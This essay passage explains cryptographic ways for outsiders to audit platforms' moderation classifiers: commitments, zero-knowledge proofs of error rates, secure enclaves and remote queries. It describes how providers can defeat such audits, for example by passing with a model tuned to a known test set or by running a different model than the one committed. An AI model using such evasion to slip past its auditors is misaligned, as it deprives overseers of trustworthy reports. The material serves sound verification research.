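A company could also give one person a different list from everyone else's. Thomas, Meiklejohn and colleagues at Google address this in *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (2023) with a Merkle tree, which condenses a whole list into one short value. Changing any entry changes the value, so two users can compare values to tell whether they have the same list. The design covers harmful links and documents as well as images.

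Cryptographic checks on a secret list or model were rare when Scheffler and Mayer did their survey. They found 82 designs in which users had to rely on something secret or on a promise from the server. About half mentioned a need for transparency, but only four, including Apple's, contained a concrete proposal for it.

### Proving a classifier's error rate

Experts can check a hash list item by item, but they would learn little from reading the millions of numbers in a classifier. A company can instead prove something about how the classifier behaves. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the two tools this requires.

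The first tool is a commitment, a value that the company computes from its model and a random number and then publishes. The value reveals nothing about the model, but the company has no feasible way to find a different model that would produce the same value.

The company then gives a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement is that the model in the envelope has an error rate no higher than some agreed limit on a given test set, where

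error rate = items that the model labels wrongly / all items in the test set.

An honest company can always convince the verifier of a true statement, while a cheating company has only a negligible chance of convincing it of a false one. According to *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which applies the idea to large language models, this prevents the company from swapping in other weights, changing the model's declared design or claiming a result that the committed weights do not achieve.

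Suppose an auditor has 10,000 labelled posts, of which 1,000 are hateful, and wants to test a platform's hate-speech classifier.

1. The platform publishes a commitment to the model, its threshold and any rules that turn scores into flags.
2. The auditor sends the platform the posts and their labels.
3. The platform runs the classifier and reports that it missed 200 hateful posts and flagged 90 harmless ones. It attaches a proof.
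4. The auditor's computer checks the proof against the commitment and the posts.

The auditor can now be sure that the committed system has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1% on these posts. If the posts are a random sample of a larger collection, recall on the whole collection is probably between 77.5% and 82.5%. On a platform where 1% of posts were hateful, about 45% of the flags would be correct if both rates stayed the same.

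The auditor should insist on separate figures for misses and wrong flags, because the classifier missed a fifth of the hateful posts even though its overall error rate was only 2.9%. The commitment should cover the threshold and rules because they can also cause errors, as they did on Bluesky.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof applies only to the test set it specifies. Luck and colleagues showed that a provider who knows the test data in advance can pass an audit with a model that performs badly on everything else. In one experiment, a model had a valid proof of accuracy above 99% but scored below 30% on fresh examples of the same kind. Of nine earlier certification schemes they examined, six were at least partly vulnerable.

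Their remedy is to use test data that are independent of the model and its training data. In the example, the platform therefore had to commit to its classifier before the auditor sent the posts. The platform has now seen those posts, so the auditor has to pay people to label a new set for the next test.

The method is also poorly suited to child abuse images because it requires sending the test set to the company, which may not lawfully hold such images. Cryptographers have methods that would let the company and the auditor compute the result together while each keeps its own data hidden. But in *Privacy-preserving Moderation of Illegal Online Content*, a report for the Alan Turing Institute, Stockwell, Wake and colleagues (2025) warn that these methods are complex to build and require the parties to exchange a lot of data.

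The labels can also be wrong. If the people who labelled the posts misread a dialect, a classifier that repeats their mistakes will get a good score and a valid proof of that score. The same is true if the test set contains no posts in that dialect.

A proof about the committed model also does not show that the platform uses that model. To show this, the platform would have to attach a second kind of proof to each decision, establishing that the committed model produced that decision for that post. Someone whose post the platform removed could check the proof without learning anything about the model. This would stop the platform from passing the audit with a carefully built classifier and then running a cheaper one.

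These checks don't explain why a classifier makes mistakes. Proofs of separate error rates for each language could have shown Perspective's bias against German text, but not its cause. In the example above, the auditor does not learn which 200 hateful posts the classifier missed. If the platform agreed to reveal the classifier's decision on each post, the auditor could look for patterns, much as the auditors of Perspective did.

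A company can also prove that it trained the committed model on a particular secret dataset by a stated procedure. An auditor would then know that the dataset had not changed since the company committed to it. Someone would still have to read the data to find out whether the labels were biased.

### How long the proofs take

Proving a result takes far longer than calculating it, because a computer has to turn every step of the model's calculation into a form that the verifier can check. *zkComposer* (2026) reports that zkGPT, a system for proving the output of language models, took 147.7 seconds to prove an answer of 64 tokens (a few dozen words) on a machine with 192 processor cores and 755 gigabytes of memory. Producing the answer on the same machine took less than a tenth of a second, so the proof took about 1,560 times as long. The model must also have been small by current standards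 to answer so quickly.

Whether this is too slow depends on what the proof is for. At two and a half minutes per post, testing the auditor's 10,000 posts would occupy one such machine for 17 days, which a large company could manage once or twice a year. It could also run a single proof for a user who appeals against losing an account. But at the same speed, proving the decision on each of the 11.7 billion items that Microsoft scanned in 2023 would have kept about 55,000 of these machines busy for the whole year. Many image classifiers are much smaller than language models, so the real figure might be far lower, but it would still be a lot of computing for a check that few users would look at.

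The methods are improving. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) generates proofs up to six times faster than an earlier general-purpose system, and its proofs are at most a third the size of those from specialised systems. Adding processors helps less than one might expect because they spend their time waiting for data from memory. *zkComposer* addresses this by splitting up the single, very large proof that earlier systems construct.

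Random checks would save much more. The platform could commit to a record as it makes each decision, and an auditor could later demand proofs for a random sample. If the platform had used a different model for 1% of its decisions, checking 300 decisions at random would expose it about 95% of the time. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, proposes such checks for AI data centres in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*. MIRI treats zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback for when the technology matures.

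### Testing inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a processor that is meant to keep even the computer's owner from seeing the data inside. The platform would load its encrypted classifier into the enclave, and the auditor would load the encrypted test posts. A program that both sides had approved would run the test and release only the error rates. The chip would then sign a statement, called an attestation, that it had run exactly this program.

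Because the classifier runs normally, the test takes little longer than usual. The platform also never sees the posts, so the auditor can reuse them. For child abuse images, an organisation such as NCMEC could keep the enclave on its own premises. The developer would then no longer have to rely on a promise that the organisation's staff would not copy the model.

In return, everyone has to trust the chip. Attestation depends on secret keys inside the processor, and Unmitigated Risk's *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn’t* reports that researchers have extracted such keys from some products, which could let someone forge attestations. Stockwell and colleagues add that enclaves can leak information indirectly, for example through the time a calculation takes. Unlike a mathematical proof, an old attestation may therefore deserve less confidence once someone finds a flaw in the chip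 that signed it.

The public may also be unable to check the attestation. Most of the enclave designs in Scheffler and Mayer's survey mentioned attestation, but in all except one, only the company running the service could verify it. That reassures a company that rents computers from somebody else but doesn't help a user who distrusts the company. For a public test, the auditor would have to publish the program and its expected signature so that others could compare them.

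### Remote queries and the Christchurch Call trials

Enclaves and proofs work best for a prepared test set. To study what happened on a platform, researchers need the platform's own records, which contain private information. With remote queries, researchers write a program and send it to the platform, which reviews it, runs it on the records and returns only the approved result, such as a table of totals.

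OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for this purpose, tried the method with several platforms under the Christchurch Call, an international effort against terrorist content that began after the 2019 attack on two mosques in New Zealand. New Zealand, the United States, Twitter and Microsoft launched the project, and OpenMined says Microsoft pledged $500,000 for the research. In the launch announcement, published by AmCham New Zealand, OpenMined's Andrew Trask said that privacy, security and logistical problems had kept most of civil society from studying major algorithms.

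In the first phase, outside researchers audited the recommendation systems of LinkedIn and the video site Dailymotion, according to OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing*. OpenDP, which supplied some of the privacy software, reports that LinkedIn opened about 70 million rows of data on what its live system had shown people. The researchers could query the rows but not read them. OpenDP's software added a little random noise to the results, a technique called differential privacy, so that nobody could work out from them whether a particular person was in the data.

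The trials showed that companies would let outsiders run their own analyses on data from a live system. This is an advance on transparency reports, in which the company chooses both the question and the method. Researchers can learn a lot about a recommendation system by counting what it showed to whom, but counting a risk classifier's flags does not reveal which of them were wrong. Someone has to read the posts to find that out, and remote queries are designed to prevent researchers from reading them.

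Researchers could partly get around this by using existing judgements. They could count how often moderators overruled the classifier in each language, or how often appeals succeeded, though these figures would share the faults of the company's own error reports. They could also ask the platform to run the classifier on their own labelled posts, which would measure errors on those posts but not on the platform's traffic. Measuring precision or recall in use would require the platform to let people label a sample inside a secure system, as the EU's rules for vetted researchers allow.

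The noise is a smaller problem, but it distorts the counts for the groups that researchers most want to study. Noise that typically changes a total by ten has little effect on a count of 100,000 wrong flags, but it could double a count of ten missed threats in a language that few users speak, or reduce it to zero.

The researchers also have to trust that the platform ran their program on complete and genuine data. If the platform made a cryptographic commitment to the records before it knew the questions, the researchers could detect later changes, but not anything left out from the beginning.

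### Use on working classifiers

No company appears to have used any of these methods to let outsiders measure the errors of a risk classifier in everyday use. Apple never released its photo-matching system, so the guarantees that Scheffler and colleagues designed have had no such system to apply to. The zero-knowledge systems described here are research projects. Enclaves are in commercial use. Stockwell and colleagues cite the example of Apple's cloud AI service, which uses them to protect customers' data from Apple, not to test a filter. The remote queries were run on live systems, but those systems recommend content rather than classify risk.

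Facebook Messenger uses a cryptographic technique called message franking in its moderation. When a user reports an abusive message, the technique lets Facebook verify that the accused person sent it, even though Facebook could not read the conversation. This prevents users from framing one another with invented messages, but it does not prevent a company from misstating how well its own classifier works.

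Stockwell and colleagues recommend that encrypted services try private set intersection and zero-knowledge proofs in controlled settings before considering wider use. The main use they have in mind is detecting illegal content without exposing people's messages. A platform that ran such a trial could also commit to its classifier and prove the error rates on fresh test data, which would take only a few weeks of computing and several thousand new labels.
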